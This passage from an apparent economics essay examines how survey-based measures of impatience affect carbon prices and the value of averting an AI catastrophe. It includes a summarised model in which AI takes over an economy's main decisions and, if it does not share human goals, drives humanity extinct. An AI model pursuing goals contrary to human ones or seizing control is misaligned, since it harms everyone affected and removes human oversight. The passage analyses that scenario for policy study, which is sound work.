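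l'Haridon and Vieider's preferred model also leaves out the curvature that η is supposed to measure. It treats each extra euro as equally valuable and explains attitudes to risk entirely by distorted probabilities and a special dislike of losses. This fitted the data better than the standard model did. They quote the economist Menahem Yaari, who called risk aversion and the falling value of extra wealth "horses of different colors". They accept that curvature matters when stakes are large, as they would be in a catastrophe, but gambles for €20 or €300 contain little information about it. If they are right, the η of zero that Dong and colleagues assign to South Africa and Ghana describes only how people there gamble.

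### Questions about lives and extinction

A few researchers have asked people directly about saving lives. In *Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (1994), Maureen Cropper, Sema Aydede and Paul Portney had about 3,000 American households choose between programmes that would save different numbers of people at different dates. For the median respondent, saving one person today was as good as saving six people in 25 years or 45 people in 100 years. The implied discount rates are 7.4% a year over 25 years and 3.9% over a century. By contrast, Dong and colleagues' calibration gives the United States a ρ of zero, which implies perfect patience. Estimates of a country's patience can therefore vary widely with the question and with how researchers convert the answers.

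Cropper's figures also don't isolate ρ, because many respondents who preferred to save people today expected technology to offer another way to save people later. In *Measuring Intergenerational Time Preference*, Shane Frederick (2003) found that how much people appear to discount future lives depends heavily on the wording of the question. When he asked people to compare a death next year with a death a century from now, most judged them equally bad.

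In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked participants to compare a world without a catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity and one that kills everyone. Most ranked extinction as the worst outcome. But fewer than a quarter of the Americans in the basic version thought the step from 80% to everyone was worse than the step from no catastrophe to 80%. When the researchers added that humanity would otherwise have a very long and very good future, about three-quarters thought so. The participants seem not to have been thinking about the lost future until the researchers described it. Pure impatience would not produce such a jump, since the added information did not change any dates.

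These participants lived in the United States or Britain, so their answers cannot replace a global sample. Surveys on AI do cover many countries, but they mostly measure attitudes. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries by the polling company Ipsos, found more excitement about AI in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America. South Americans also have low patience scores, but the two results may not both reflect a lack of concern for the future, because nervousness about AI depends partly on how likely people think it is to do harm. That belief would enter a cost-benefit calculation as a probability. Someone who expects no catastrophe and someone who expects one but doesn't care about the future might give Ipsos the same answer.

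### The democratic case for counting impatience

If researchers solved all these problems and knew exactly how impatient people are, one argument for using the result would be that taxpayers pay for precautions and never agreed to live by the ethics of a few hundred economists. Dong and colleagues write that reasonable people can disagree about how to weigh wellbeing, and that their views are partly cultural. Since experts' values differ systematically from the public's, they conclude that published carbon prices are "unrepresentative and too high". They also see the ethical approach to discounting as the product of a tradition, which they trace to Aristotle's condemnation of usury, an idea that Augustine and the Prophet Muhammad later adopted. But a principle common to Greek philosophy, Christianity and Islam is hardly unique to the West, and its origin would not make it wrong.

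In *The Social Rate of Discount and the Optimal Rate of Investment* (1963), the American economist Stephen Marglin argued that a democratic government represents its present citizens, so future people count only as far as those citizens care about them. But he denied that private saving reveals how much they care. One person saving alone for future generations achieves almost nothing. A law that makes everyone contribute costs that person the same amount and achieves far more, so they might reasonably refuse to save alone and still vote for the law.

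This undermines the use of the Global Preference Survey even for someone who accepts the democratic principle. The relevant evidence would be what people want their governments to do for the future, and a respondent who takes €100 today has expressed no opinion about that. Hyperbolic discounting adds another problem, because a government that wanted to respect a person's preferences would have to choose among several discount rates. Under the formula above, the same person discounts the coming year at 33%, the year that begins a decade from now at 8%, and the year that begins in half a century at 2%.

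### The case against

Ramsey thought the term for pure time preference in his rule should be zero. He called discounting later enjoyments relative to earlier ones "ethically indefensible" and blamed the practice on a weak imagination. The philosopher Derek Parfit developed the argument in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Nobody thinks an injury matters less because the victim is farther from the person who caused it, and Parfit saw no reason to treat time differently. A particular future harm may deserve less weight because the victims may be richer or because it may never happen. But economists can account for wealth and probability directly, and once they do, they have no reason to discount the harm for its date alone.

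At the average country's ρ of 2.5%, one death today counts as much as 12 equally bad deaths a century from now. At Nicaragua's ρ, it counts as much as more than 100 such deaths, and at the American ρ, exactly one. Someone who spends too much at 30 and is poor at 70 at least chose this for themselves, but the people who would die in a century have no say in the decision, and a majority of people alive today cannot consent for them.

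A defender of democracy can reply that someone alive has to decide, and that economists with a ρ of zero have no better mandate from the unborn than anyone else. This is a good argument against letting experts overrule an elected government, but a much weaker one for building impatience into the calculation that the government receives. Voters can still reject a policy after hearing that it would save many lives a century from now, but if the calculation has already discounted those lives to a twelfth of their number, voters may never learn how many are at stake.

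Partiality is a more serious objection to Parfit. Most people think that parents may care more about their own children than about strangers, so perhaps a generation may favour itself and its children over distant descendants. Kenneth Arrow's worry about endless sacrifice for the future has a similar basis. But neither argument supports a constant yearly rate. People alive today have no closer tie to strangers born in 100 years than to strangers born in 200, yet a ρ of 2.5% gives the earlier group 12 times the weight. Parfit also argued that special ties may justify giving more help to one's own children, but not seriously harming someone else's. Partiality therefore does little to excuse an AI catastrophe that the present generation causes, rather than just fails to prevent.

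Philosophers are less united on this than Ramsey's language suggests. *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (Nesje, Drupp and Freeman, 2023) reports a survey of philosophers with expertise in discounting, who as a group strongly supported a discount rate of 2%, which most economists also accept. One participant held that it is acceptable, and sometimes obligatory, to give more weight to people who are "nearer and dearer". Only 29 philosophers took part, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action*, so the result is weak evidence about the profession as a whole.

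Economists who agree on a 2% discount rate can also disagree about impatience (ρ). A ρ of zero, an η of 1.5 and growth of 1.3% give a rate of 1.95%, while a ρ of 0.7% and an η of 1 give 2% at the same growth rate. Both sets of values would lead to much the same climate policy. They give different results when economists discount lives or wellbeing directly, because then only ρ reduces the weight of a future loss.

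Parfit and Stern were mainly concerned with harm to people not yet born, but an AI catastrophe in 20 years would kill most of the people who could answer a survey today. A 30-year-old who cares less about being alive at 50 than about living well now is taking a risk with their own life, and a government has more reason to respect that choice than a choice to discount someone else's life. The case for counting public impatience is therefore stronger for the deaths of people now alive than for the loss of everyone who would have come after them, and a single ρ cannot reflect this difference.

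## What the global parameters do to the carbon price

Dong and colleagues have twice run parameters from the same survey answers through a climate-economy model, combining the answers differently each time. One result supports a lower carbon price and the other a higher one. In 2024 they used one ρ and one η for each country, and the typical country's preferences implied a lower carbon price than the typical economist's. In their 2025 paper they used a separate ρ and η for each respondent, and the average carbon price was more than five times the price for average preferences.

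### One carbon price per country

The 2024 study uses a single-region version of FUND, a model first developed in the 1990s. In this version, energy use produces emissions, emissions warm the climate and warming lowers productivity. Dong and colleagues assumed SSP2, a middle-of-the-range scenario for growth and emissions, and calculated the price of a tonne emitted in 2015 separately for each country's ρ and η. India's carbon price is therefore the value that a planner with the average Indian's preferences would put on damage to the whole world, not only to India.

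The median economist's parameters imply a price of $24 per tonne of carbon, and the median country's imply $10, with 90% of countries between $2 and $60. Dong and colleagues report $4 for the median person in the world. Per tonne of carbon dioxide, the three medians are about $6.50, $2.70 and $1.10, far below the Biden-era price of $190. Most of that gap comes from the model, which gives only about $8 even with the parameters implied by the 2023 US guidance.

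The Ramsey rule explains much of the difference between countries. If consumption grows by 1.75% a year, close to the recent world average, the US parameters give a discount rate of 0 + 1.44 × 1.75% = 2.5%, and the 76-country averages give 2.51% + 1.75 × 1.75% = 5.6%. A loss 100 years away keeps about 8% of its value at the US rate and 0.4% at the average rate, so the values differ by a factor of about 20. Carbon prices differ less because some of the damage comes sooner. Canada, whose parameters are close to those of the US, has a price of $37.7/tC, four times the $9.3 that the 76-country averages give.

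The drop from $10 for the median country to $4 for the median person comes mostly from a change in calibration, not from counting people instead of countries. The $4 comes from the population-weighted version, in which most countries get a higher ρ and η. Croatia's price, for example, is $4.2 in that version and $9.9 in the main one. Ranking people by their countries' prices in the main version puts the median person at roughly $10 too. Limiting the calibration to Europe and North America raises the country prices to about the level of the economists' prices, and the gap between the public and the experts largely disappears.

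Dong and colleagues' grouping of countries by ρ and η shows a more complicated pattern than their abstract, which states that the carbon price is substantially higher in the global north than in the south.

| Group | People | Average income | ρ | η | Carbon price ($/tC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest countries | 0.6 billion | $3,600 | 2.48% | 0.33 | 46.0 |
| Group with India | 2.5 billion | $17,000 | 3.63% | 2.54 | 4.6 |
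| Other middle-income countries | 1.4 billion | $16,500 | 2.73% | 1.69 | 9.8 |
| Richest countries, with China | 2.1 billion | $42,600 | 0.44% | 1.68 | 21.7 |

The poorest group has by far the highest carbon price, even though its people are much less patient than those in the richest group. This is because its η is close to zero, so the model barely discounts for growth. Botswana, for example, has a ρ of 1.61% and an η of zero, which gives a discount rate of 1.6% however fast consumption grows, and a price of $87.9.

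The 2024 study's conclusion that published carbon prices are too high is also based only on preferences, and other research suggests the prices are too low. Tol (2025), in *Meta-emulation*, compared the assumptions behind published prices with the wider research on climate damage, discounting and risk aversion. Correcting the mismatches raised the median price by $29/tC. Moore, Drupp and colleagues, in *Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon*, report that experts also believe published estimates are too low.

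### One carbon price per person

The economists' parameters imply an average price of $34.8/tC, compared with $15.4 for the 76 countries, or $12.2 after weighting the countries by population. This compares individual economists with national averages. Averaging about 1,000 people in each country before calculating a price hides the most patient among them, and most variation in patience is between people in the same country.

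In the 2025 paper, Dong and colleagues calculated a separate carbon price for each of 79,273 respondents instead of averaging within countries first. They priced emissions in 2020 this time, and weighted the results to represent the world's population. The average price was $30.5/tC, while the price for a single person with the average ρ of 3.4% and the average η of 2.2 was only $5.4/tC. Dong and colleagues call the $25.1 difference the Weitzman premium, after Martin Weitzman. The average is close to the economists' $34.8, so much of the gap between experts and the public in the 2024 study came from averaging within countries first.

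| Calibration | Average of individual prices ($/tC) | Price for average preferences ($/tC) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 30.5 | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| Population-weighted matching | 26.1 | 1.8 | 14.4 |
| Europe and North America only | 36.1 | 8.8 | 4.1 |

Across all the paper's sensitivity tests, the ratio of the average price to the price for average preferences ranged from 2.7 to 195. A very high ratio can result from a price for average preferences that is close to zero, rather than from a high average price. In the table, the average price varies between $26 and $36, while the price for average preferences varies by a factor of almost five.

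### Why patient people dominate the average

Suppose one person discounts at 1% a year and another at 7%, and both consider a $1 million loss 100 years from now. Its present value is $368,000 for the patient person and about $900 for the impatient one. The mean of the two values is $184,000, ten times the $18,000 from discounting at their average rate of 4%. The impatient person contributes almost nothing to the mean, so raising their rate to 10% or 20% would barely change it.

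A single rate R can reproduce the mean present value of a loss H years away:

e^(−RH) = (1/n) × [e^(−r₁H) + … + e^(−rₙH)]

Freeman and Groom (2014) calculate in *Positively gamma discounting* that R for this pair is 4% for a loss next year, 2.8% for a loss 30 years away, 1.7% at 100 years and 1.2% at 400 years. Two people who discount at 3% and 5% have the same average rate but disagree less, so their R falls only to 3.6% at 100 years. The premium therefore grows with both the amount of disagreement and the delay.

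Weitzman developed this argument in 1998 for uncertainty about future interest rates. If the right rate could turn out to be high or low, the cases with a high rate hardly affect the present value of very distant effects. He concluded, in words that Pannell Discussions' *Weitzman discounting* (2019) quotes, that the "lowest possible" rate should apply to the far-distant future. In 2001 he applied the same averaging to disagreement. He had asked economists by email which rate to use for climate projects and received 2,160 answers, ranging from −3% to 27% with a mean of about 4%. The answers roughly followed a gamma distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of high values, which gives a simple formula:

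R(H) = (α/H) × ln(1 + H/β)

With Freeman and Groom's estimates of α = 2.54 and β = 63.08, the discount rate falls from 4.0% for a loss next year to 2.4% for a loss in 100 years and 1.3% for a loss in 400 years. Britain, France, Norway and Denmark have adopted official discount rates that decline with the time horizon, and Freeman, Groom and Pizer considered how the United States might estimate such rates from data.

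Dong and colleagues' model gives a carbon price of $27.3/tC at the mean discount rate of Weitzman's economists and $44.2 when each economist's answer is counted separately, a premium of 62%. The premium for the global sample is 464%. The gamma formula also works poorly for the global sample. Fitting separate gamma curves to ρ and η gives a price of $13.2, less than half the $30.5 from the individual values. When Dong and colleagues allowed for the correlation between ρ and η, the formula's discount rate eventually turned negative and the price became infinite.

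### Whose preferences count for how much

The average of $30.5 gives everyone in the world equal weight. Dong and colleagues also tried three other rules.

| Rule | Price for average preferences ($/tC) | Average of prices ($/tC) | Share of people with a lower price than the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, one vote | 5.4 | 30.5 | 77% |
| One country, one vote | 6.7 | 34.0 | 78% |
| One dollar, one vote | 7.5 | 43.1 | 82% |
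| Equity weights | 10.3 | 55.4 | 88% |

Weighting by money and weighting in favour of the poor both raise the carbon price, because both reduce the influence of middle-income countries, which have the lowest prices. One dollar, one vote gives more influence to rich countries, where people are patient, while equity weights give more to the poorest countries, where η is close to zero.

Economists more often apply equity weights to damage, so that a dollar lost by a poor person counts for more. Zito Guerriero and colleagues cite an estimate that this can raise the carbon price eightfold. They found equity weighting in almost 40% of studies from 2000 to 2005 but in fewer than 5% of those from 2020 to 2025. Dong and colleagues weight people's preferences instead, and their one-region model doesn't account for where the damage falls.

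If the price were instead set by majority vote, and everyone voted according to the price their own parameters imply, the median would win, because a majority would prefer it to any higher or lower price. That implied price is below $30.5 for about 77% of people, so most would vote to lower a price of $30.5. The 2024 study mainly compared medians and the 2025 paper compares averages, which is another reason their conclusions differ.

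### What averaging assumes

Averaging people's discount rates and averaging their present values both give each person one vote. For the two people above, the rate for a loss 100 years away is 4% if we average their discount rates and 1.7% if we average their present values. Averaging present values gives more influence to people who value the future highly, because a very patient person can raise the average a lot, while even the most impatient person cannot value a harm below zero. Someone who thinks the present generation should protect its distant descendants may welcome this extra influence, but giving each person one vote does not require it.

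Freeman and Groom describe one possible justification, a model in which people with different values of ρ trade with one another. The impatient consume more early on and the patient consume most of what is left for the distant future, so the market's long-run discount rate approaches the rate of the patient. But the market rate matches Weitzman's simple average only if wealth multiplied by ρ is the same for everyone. In an economy without growth, a person with a ρ of 1% would need seven times the wealth of a person with a ρ of 7%. If they started with equal wealth, the patient person would get an eighth of the weight, and the rate for a loss 100 years away would be 3.1% instead of 1.7%.

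A declining rate can also lead a government to abandon its own plans. Today, the average of our two people's present values implies a rate of about 1% between 2126 and 2127. In 2126, two people with the same pair of preferences would discount that year at 4%. A government that follows the rule today would therefore plan for its successors to use the 1% rate, but successors who follow the same rule would use 4%.

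Freeman and Groom's main objection is that Weitzman's question did not make clear what kind of answer he wanted. If the economists gave ethical opinions, a larger survey would only measure their disagreement more accurately. If they were forecasting interest rates, their differences were errors that averaging should mostly cancel out, so the discount rate would hardly decline over longer horizons. Even if the 2,160 answers contained no more information than 12 independent forecasts, the 400-year rate would still be 72% of the short-term rate, compared with 32% under Weitzman's method. Weitzman's method gives a carbon price three times as high.

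Respondents to the Global Preference Survey were describing their own preferences, not making forecasts, so it is more natural to treat their differences as real disagreement. But their answers also contain mistakes, which inflate the premium. Suppose everyone really discounts at 4%, but people misjudge the choices, so half the answers imply 1% and half imply 7%. Averaging present values would treat these errors as disagreement and again produce a rate of 1.7% at 100 years. Using country averages removes much of this noise, but also removes the real differences between people. The correct premium probably lies somewhere between the results of the two methods, but a single round of interviews is not enough to determine where.

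### Respondents at zero

Dong and colleagues' cut-off at zero affects nearly two in five respondents. About 5% have a zero for both parameters, 23% for η alone and 10% for ρ alone. These respondents strongly influence the average price, and we can roughly estimate by how much from the country results.

In the version of the 2024 study limited to Europe and North America, the Netherlands has a ρ of zero, an η of 0.15 and a price of $169/tC. The 5% of respondents with zeros for both parameters must have an even higher price, so they contribute at least $8 to the $30.5 average. The 23% with an η of zero but a nonzero ρ have an average ρ of about 3.5%. Kazakhstan has nearly the same parameters in that version and a price of $35.5, so this group contributes about another $8. Roughly half of the average therefore comes from the 28% of respondents with an η of zero.

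Some of these respondents probably misunderstood the risk questions, as some in Vietnam apparently did. Such mistakes raise the world's average carbon price. Removing the cut-off would not solve the problem, because it would give many of these respondents negative parameters and even higher prices. The risk answers also explain most of the difference in average price between men ($39) and women ($30), whose ρ is almost the same.

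The 15% of respondents with a ρ of zero raise a similar difficulty, because the survey cannot distinguish between very low discount rates. It measures patience least precisely among the most patient people, whose preferences have the most influence on the value of distant losses.

Dong and colleagues also compared their country carbon prices with government policy and public opinion. Countries with higher calibrated prices tend to have higher actual carbon prices and plan larger emission cuts. But their residents are, if anything, slightly less willing to give up 1% of their income for climate policy and less supportive of a carbon tax. Dong and colleagues suggest that these answers may reflect frustration with government. Choices about one's own money may also be a poor measure of what people want governments to do for the future.

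## How impatience changes the value of averting an AI catastrophe

A carbon price mostly measures the value of lost income, and it depends on both pure time preference (ρ) and η because an extra dollar matters less to richer people. Human extinction would end lives, and economic growth is a much weaker reason to discount a lost life than a lost dollar, so the discounting depends mostly on ρ. If the catastrophe is ten years away, moving from the American ρ of zero to the 76-country average roughly halves the value of preventing it for someone who counts only the people alive at that time, and divides it by more than 30 for someone who also counts future generations.

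### Why growth mostly drops out

Take one year of life at date t, when consumption is c(t). It adds u(c(t)) to total wellbeing, on a scale where zero means a life barely worth living. To express this in dollars of that year, divide by the wellbeing that one more dollar would bring, u′(c(t)):

value in year-t dollars = u(c(t)) / u′(c(t))

To convert year-t dollars into today's dollars, multiply by the discount factor behind the Ramsey rule, e^(−ρt) × u′(c(t)) / u′(c(0)). The two u′(c(t)) terms cancel:

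value in today's dollars = e^(−ρt) × u(c(t)) / u′(c(0))

Growth makes each future dollar worth less, but it also makes people willing to give up proportionally more dollars for a year of life. These effects cancel, so the value of a future year of life depends only on the wellbeing in that year, discounted at the rate of pure time preference, ρ.

Suppose that η is 1, growth is 1.3% a year, and people who consume $50,000 a year value a year of life at $200,000. A century from now, they will consume about $183,000 a year and value a year of life at $972,000. With a ρ of zero, the Ramsey rate is 1.3%, and the present value of that future year is $265,000. This is a third more than the value of a year of life today, because richer people have somewhat better lives. With a ρ of 2.51%, the present value is about $21,500.

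An analyst who kept the value at $200,000 and discounted it at the same 1.3% would get $54,500, about a fifth of the correct figure. Official rates such as 3% and 7% are for discounting money, so an agency that applies them to future deaths must also raise the dollar value of a life as income grows.

The growth rate still matters through u(c(t)), since it determines how much better future lives will be. This correction is small at 1.3% growth, but it could be large at the growth rates some economists expect from advanced AI.

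### Delay and the length of the future lost

If every year of life brings the same wellbeing, impatience affects the value of averting extinction through two factors. One is the delay of T years before the catastrophe, which multiplies the value by e^(−ρT). The other is the length of the future that the catastrophe would destroy. For people who would otherwise have lived another L years, the discounted length is

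(1 − e^(−ρL)) / ρ

and for an endless future with a constant extinction hazard m from other causes, it is 1/(ρ + m). The table applies both factors to three values of ρ from Dong and colleagues, with a hazard of 0.1% a year and a constant population.

| | ρ = 0 (United States) | ρ = 2.51% (mean of 76 countries) | ρ = 4.66% (Nicaragua) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight left after a 10-year delay | 100% | 78% | 63% |
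| Discounted years, 40 years left to live | 40 | 25 | 18 |
| Discounted years, endless future | 1,000 | 38 | 21 |
| Both factors, 40 years left | 40 | 20 | 11 |
| Both factors, endless future | 990 | 30 | 13 |

A ten-year delay makes little difference even at Nicaragua's ρ. The length of the future matters far more, but only to people who count future generations. For them, the average country's ρ reduces the value of prevention by a factor of 34, and Nicaragua's by a factor of 76. For people who count only the living, the factors are 2 and 3.5.

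With a ρ of zero, counting future generations multiplies the discounted years lost by 25. At the average country's ρ, it increases them by only about half, and at Nicaragua's ρ by less than a fifth. Nine-tenths of the 38 discounted years in the middle column come from the first 88 calendar years, so someone who discounts at 2.51% and counts every future generation will reach almost the same answer as someone who stops counting after their grandchildren's generation.

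Impatience also makes the assumed extinction hazard almost irrelevant. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, note that a constant hazard m gives humanity an expected lifespan of 1/m, and that natural risks alone would probably leave at least a few hundred thousand years. Replacing the 1,000 years in the table with 300,000 raises the value 300-fold for someone with a ρ of zero, but only from 38 to 40 for someone with a ρ of 2.51%.

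Population growth partly offsets impatience for anyone who wants to maximise total rather than average wellbeing. The discount rate becomes ρ − n, where n is the population growth rate. If n is 0.5%, the 38 years become 47, and with a ρ of zero the sum has no limit, because the population grows faster than the hazard reduces its chance of surviving.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley base their case on the interests of people now alive rather than those of future generations. Longtermists, who give priority to humanity's long-run future, often argue that extinction would be an overwhelming loss because so many future people would never live. Shulman and Thornley object that a government acting on this argument would impose extreme costs on the present generation for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would not accept. Using Toby Ord's estimates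 for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they calculate that an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

The objection applies only if ρ is close to zero. At the average country's ρ, future generations add too little value to justify extreme sacrifices. Shulman and Thornley's own argument still holds at every ρ in the table, though it is up to 70% weaker.

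An average of 40 years left also hides differences by age. With a ρ of zero, someone with 60 years left loses three times as much as someone with 20 years left. With a ρ of 2.51%, they lose only twice as much, because impatience reduces the loss most for people with the most years left.

People now alive are those whose impatience there is most reason to count, but the choice of ρ changes the value of saving their lives by a factor of only two to four. Most of the effect of using global preferences therefore depends on letting today's respondents discount the lives of people not yet born.

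### Averaging people who disagree

So far everyone has had the same ρ. Now suppose one person has a ρ of zero and another a ρ of 5%. The first gives a loss 100 years away its full weight and the second gives it 0.7% of that weight, so the average is 50%. Discounting at their average rate of 2.5% would give 8%. Averaging the discount factors instead of the rates therefore multiplies the value of averting the loss by 6.1. Over ten years, the two methods give 80% and 78%, a ratio of 1.03.

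This effect, which is behind the Weitzman premium, matters even for an AI catastrophe only ten years away because of the length factor. An endless future is worth 1,000 discounted years to the patient person and 20 to the impatient one. The average is 510, compared with 38 at their average ρ. With the ten-year delay included, averaging the two people's values gives 17 times as much as using their average ρ. If both count only people with 40 years left to live, it gives 1.3 times as much.

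In Dong and colleagues' calibration of individual respondents, about 15% have a ρ of zero. If each of them values an endless future as 1,000 years, they add 150 years to the world average, about five times the 29 years implied by the average respondent's ρ of 3.4%. If their ρ were 1%, they would add only 14 years, and the Global Preference Survey cannot distinguish 1% from zero. An average over individuals would therefore depend mainly on a difference the survey did not measure.

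The timing of benefits matters as well. The largest ratio in Dong and colleagues' tests, 195, came from a damage function in which warming brings benefits at first and harm later. Impatient people give little weight to the later harm, so they count mostly the benefits, while patient people count mostly the harm. Advanced AI could have the same profile if it made people much richer for some decades before a catastrophe. An impatient person might then reasonably prefer to have the AI and accept the later catastrophe, so patient and impatient people would disagree about whether the AI was worth having as well as about the size of the loss.

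### Willingness to pay in a model of AI takeover

Growiec and Prettner's model includes such gains. It begins when AI takes over the main decisions in an economy where machines can do all the work. Output can then grow as fast as the stock of computing hardware, which has historically grown 20% to 30% a year. Without a takeover, output grows 1.75% a year. If the AI shares human goals, people enjoy the faster growth indefinitely. If it does not, humanity dies out, immediately or later, and wellbeing falls to zero.

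Growiec and Prettner calculate what share of consumption society would give up every year, forever, to remove the risk while keeping the growth. They do this only for an η of 1, because they find that with a higher η society would either refuse the AI or give up almost everything. The table shows their results for growth of 30% a year.

| Risk removed | ρ = 0.2% | ρ = 1% | ρ = 3% | ρ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
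| Certain extinction 100 years after takeover | almost 100% | almost 100% | 92% | 27% |
| 10% chance of immediate extinction | almost 100% | 98% | 87% | 81% |
| 1% chance of immediate extinction, then 1% chance of extinction after 50 years | 96% | 52% | 25% | 18% |

Between a ρ of 3% and a ρ of 5%, willingness to pay collapses for the distant catastrophe and barely moves for the immediate one. With an η of 1, the model reduces to a short formula. Society gives up a share 1 − e^(−x), where

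x = p × (ln C₀ + g/ρ) for a probability p of immediate extinction

x = e^(−ρT) × (ln C₀ + gT + g/ρ) for certain extinction after T years

C₀ is today's consumption as a multiple of subsistence, and g is the growth rate that AI brings. For extinction in 100 years, raising ρ from 3% to 5% reduces the factor e^(−ρT) from 5% to 0.7%. The formula for immediate extinction has no such factor, so the same increase only reduces the value of the growth that people would miss, as g/ρ falls from 10 to 6. If AI brought growth of 5% instead of 30%, willingness to pay to remove the immediate 10% risk would be 71% with ρ at 3% and 69% with ρ at 5%.

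Impatience greatly shortens the effective length of an endless future, but it has less effect here because Growiec and Prettner assume that society pays every year for ever. A higher ρ therefore shrinks the total cost along with the total benefit, and the length factor cancels. It would not shrink the cost of an up-front payment. To remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of immediate extinction, society in this model would pay 0.21% of consumption every year for ever at a ρ of 3%, or 0.17% at a ρ of 5%. If it had to pay everything in the first year, it would give up about 7% of that year's consumption at a ρ of 3%, or about 3% at a ρ of 5%. Much of the cost of AI safety research would fall in the years before powerful AI arrives, so impatience probably matters more than the published results suggest.

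The published figures imply a ln C₀ of about 10.8, which makes today's consumption 47,000 times subsistence. For someone who consumes $47,000 a year, subsistence would be one dollar a year. A multiple of 50 is more plausible and would put subsistence at $940. It lowers the willingness to pay for avoiding extinction in 100 years from 92% to 89% at a ρ of 3%, and from 27% to 24% at 5%. For the immediate 10% risk, willingness to pay falls from 87% to 75% at 3%, and from 81% to 63% at 5%. Impatience still matters much more for the distant catastrophe.

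### When the catastrophe might come

Growiec and Prettner measure the delay from the moment of takeover. The delay from today also includes the time until AI becomes capable of a takeover, and forecasts of that time differ by decades.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey that defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions,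 gave a median of 2047.

Others expect powerful AI much sooner. According to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026), Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said in November that the chance of reaching this lower milestone by then was over 50%, and provisionally estimated it at 65%. The same month, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They define this milestone roughly as when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

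These dates give a sense of the possible delays, but they aren't forecasts of catastrophe, which might come long after the milestone or never. In the next table, the person has 40 years left to live as of 2026, so a later catastrophe destroys fewer of those years. The endless future again has a 0.1% annual hazard from other causes.

| Year of catastrophe | 40 years left: ρ = 0 | ρ = 2.51% | ρ = 4.66% | Endless future: ρ = 0 | ρ = 2.51% | ρ = 4.66% |
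|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 39 | 24 | 17 | 999 | 37 | 20 |
| 2039 | 27 | 14 | 8 | 987 | 27 | 11 |
| 2050 | 16 | 7 | 4 | 976 | 20 | 7 |
| 2065 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 962 | 14 | 3 |

The date of the catastrophe matters about as much as the choice of ρ to someone who counts only people now alive. Moving it from 2050 to 2027 multiplies the loss by 2.4 with a ρ of zero and by 4.7 with Nicaragua's ρ. The date matters even to a perfectly patient person in this group, because fewer of today's people would still be alive at a later catastrophe. It hardly matters to someone who also counts future generations and has a ρ of zero.

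Forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress, which is a good reason to give the early dates substantial weight. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, and that experts had underestimated it too. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, for example, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would complete software tasks that take a human 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability. Three days before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

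A planner who cannot decide between the forecasts should also not use the average date. Suppose the catastrophe is equally likely to come in 2027 or in 2050. At Nicaragua's ρ, a loss keeps 95% of its weight if it comes in 2027 and 33% if it comes in 2050, for an average of 64%, but it would keep only 56% at the midpoint. Uncertainty about the date raises the value of prevention because discounting reduces the early losses so little.

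### Whether extinction risk weakens the case for preventing it

Impatience may depend on how dangerous people think AI is. In the model from Growiec and Prettner's *The Paradox of Doom*, an extinction hazard adds to the discount rate of a selfish person, a family line and society as a whole. Growiec and Prettner conclude that news of a higher extinction risk would make people more impatient, and so less willing to invest in the future, including in preventing extinction.

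They allow one exception, for measures that people believe will lower the hazard. Any measure worth considering as prevention is meant to do that, so the exception covers most of the cases that matter. Suppose AI adds a yearly extinction hazard of a to the 0.1% from other causes, and ρ is 2.51%. The discounted length of the future is then 1/(2.61% + a) years. The table shows how many discounted years different measures would add.

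| Yearly hazard from AI | Discounted years as things stand | Gain from removing the hazard | Gain from halving it | Gain from cutting it by 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 36.9 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 1% | 27.7 | 10.6 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| 5% | 13.1 | 25.2 | 6.4 | 0.2 |

Removing the hazard is worth more when the hazard is larger, and over this range the same is true of halving it. The paradox appears only in the last column. When AI brings a 5% chance of extinction every year, permanently cutting that chance by 0.1 percentage points is worth an eighth of what the same cut would be worth if it removed the whole danger, because humanity will probably not last long enough to benefit much. The case for large safety measures is therefore stronger when the remaining risk is high, even though the case for small ones is weaker.

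Dangers unrelated to AI can also reduce the value of averting an AI catastrophe. If nuclear war and pandemics together carried an extinction hazard of 1% a year for ever, a future saved from AI would last 100 years on average instead of 1,000. That would cut the value by 90% for someone with a ρ of zero who counts future generations, but by only a quarter at the average country's ρ, because impatient people already give little weight to most of the years that the other dangers threaten. The loss is also much smaller if the danger passes. With a hazard of 1% for 50 years and 0.1% afterwards, the future would last about 650 years on average.

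Analysts can create a false version of the paradox by counting the same risk twice. This happens if they multiply the loss by the probability of an AI catastrophe, then discount the rescued future at a rate that still includes the AI hazard they have assumed is gone. With an AI hazard of 1% and a ρ of zero, they would value the rescued future at 91 years instead of 1,000.

The paradox is much stronger for investments that don't reduce extinction risk. A sea wall that will protect a city in 100 years loses 63% of its value if humanity faces an extra 1% extinction hazard every year until then. For the same reason, more dangerous AI lowers the social cost of carbon, even though it raises the value of making AI safe.

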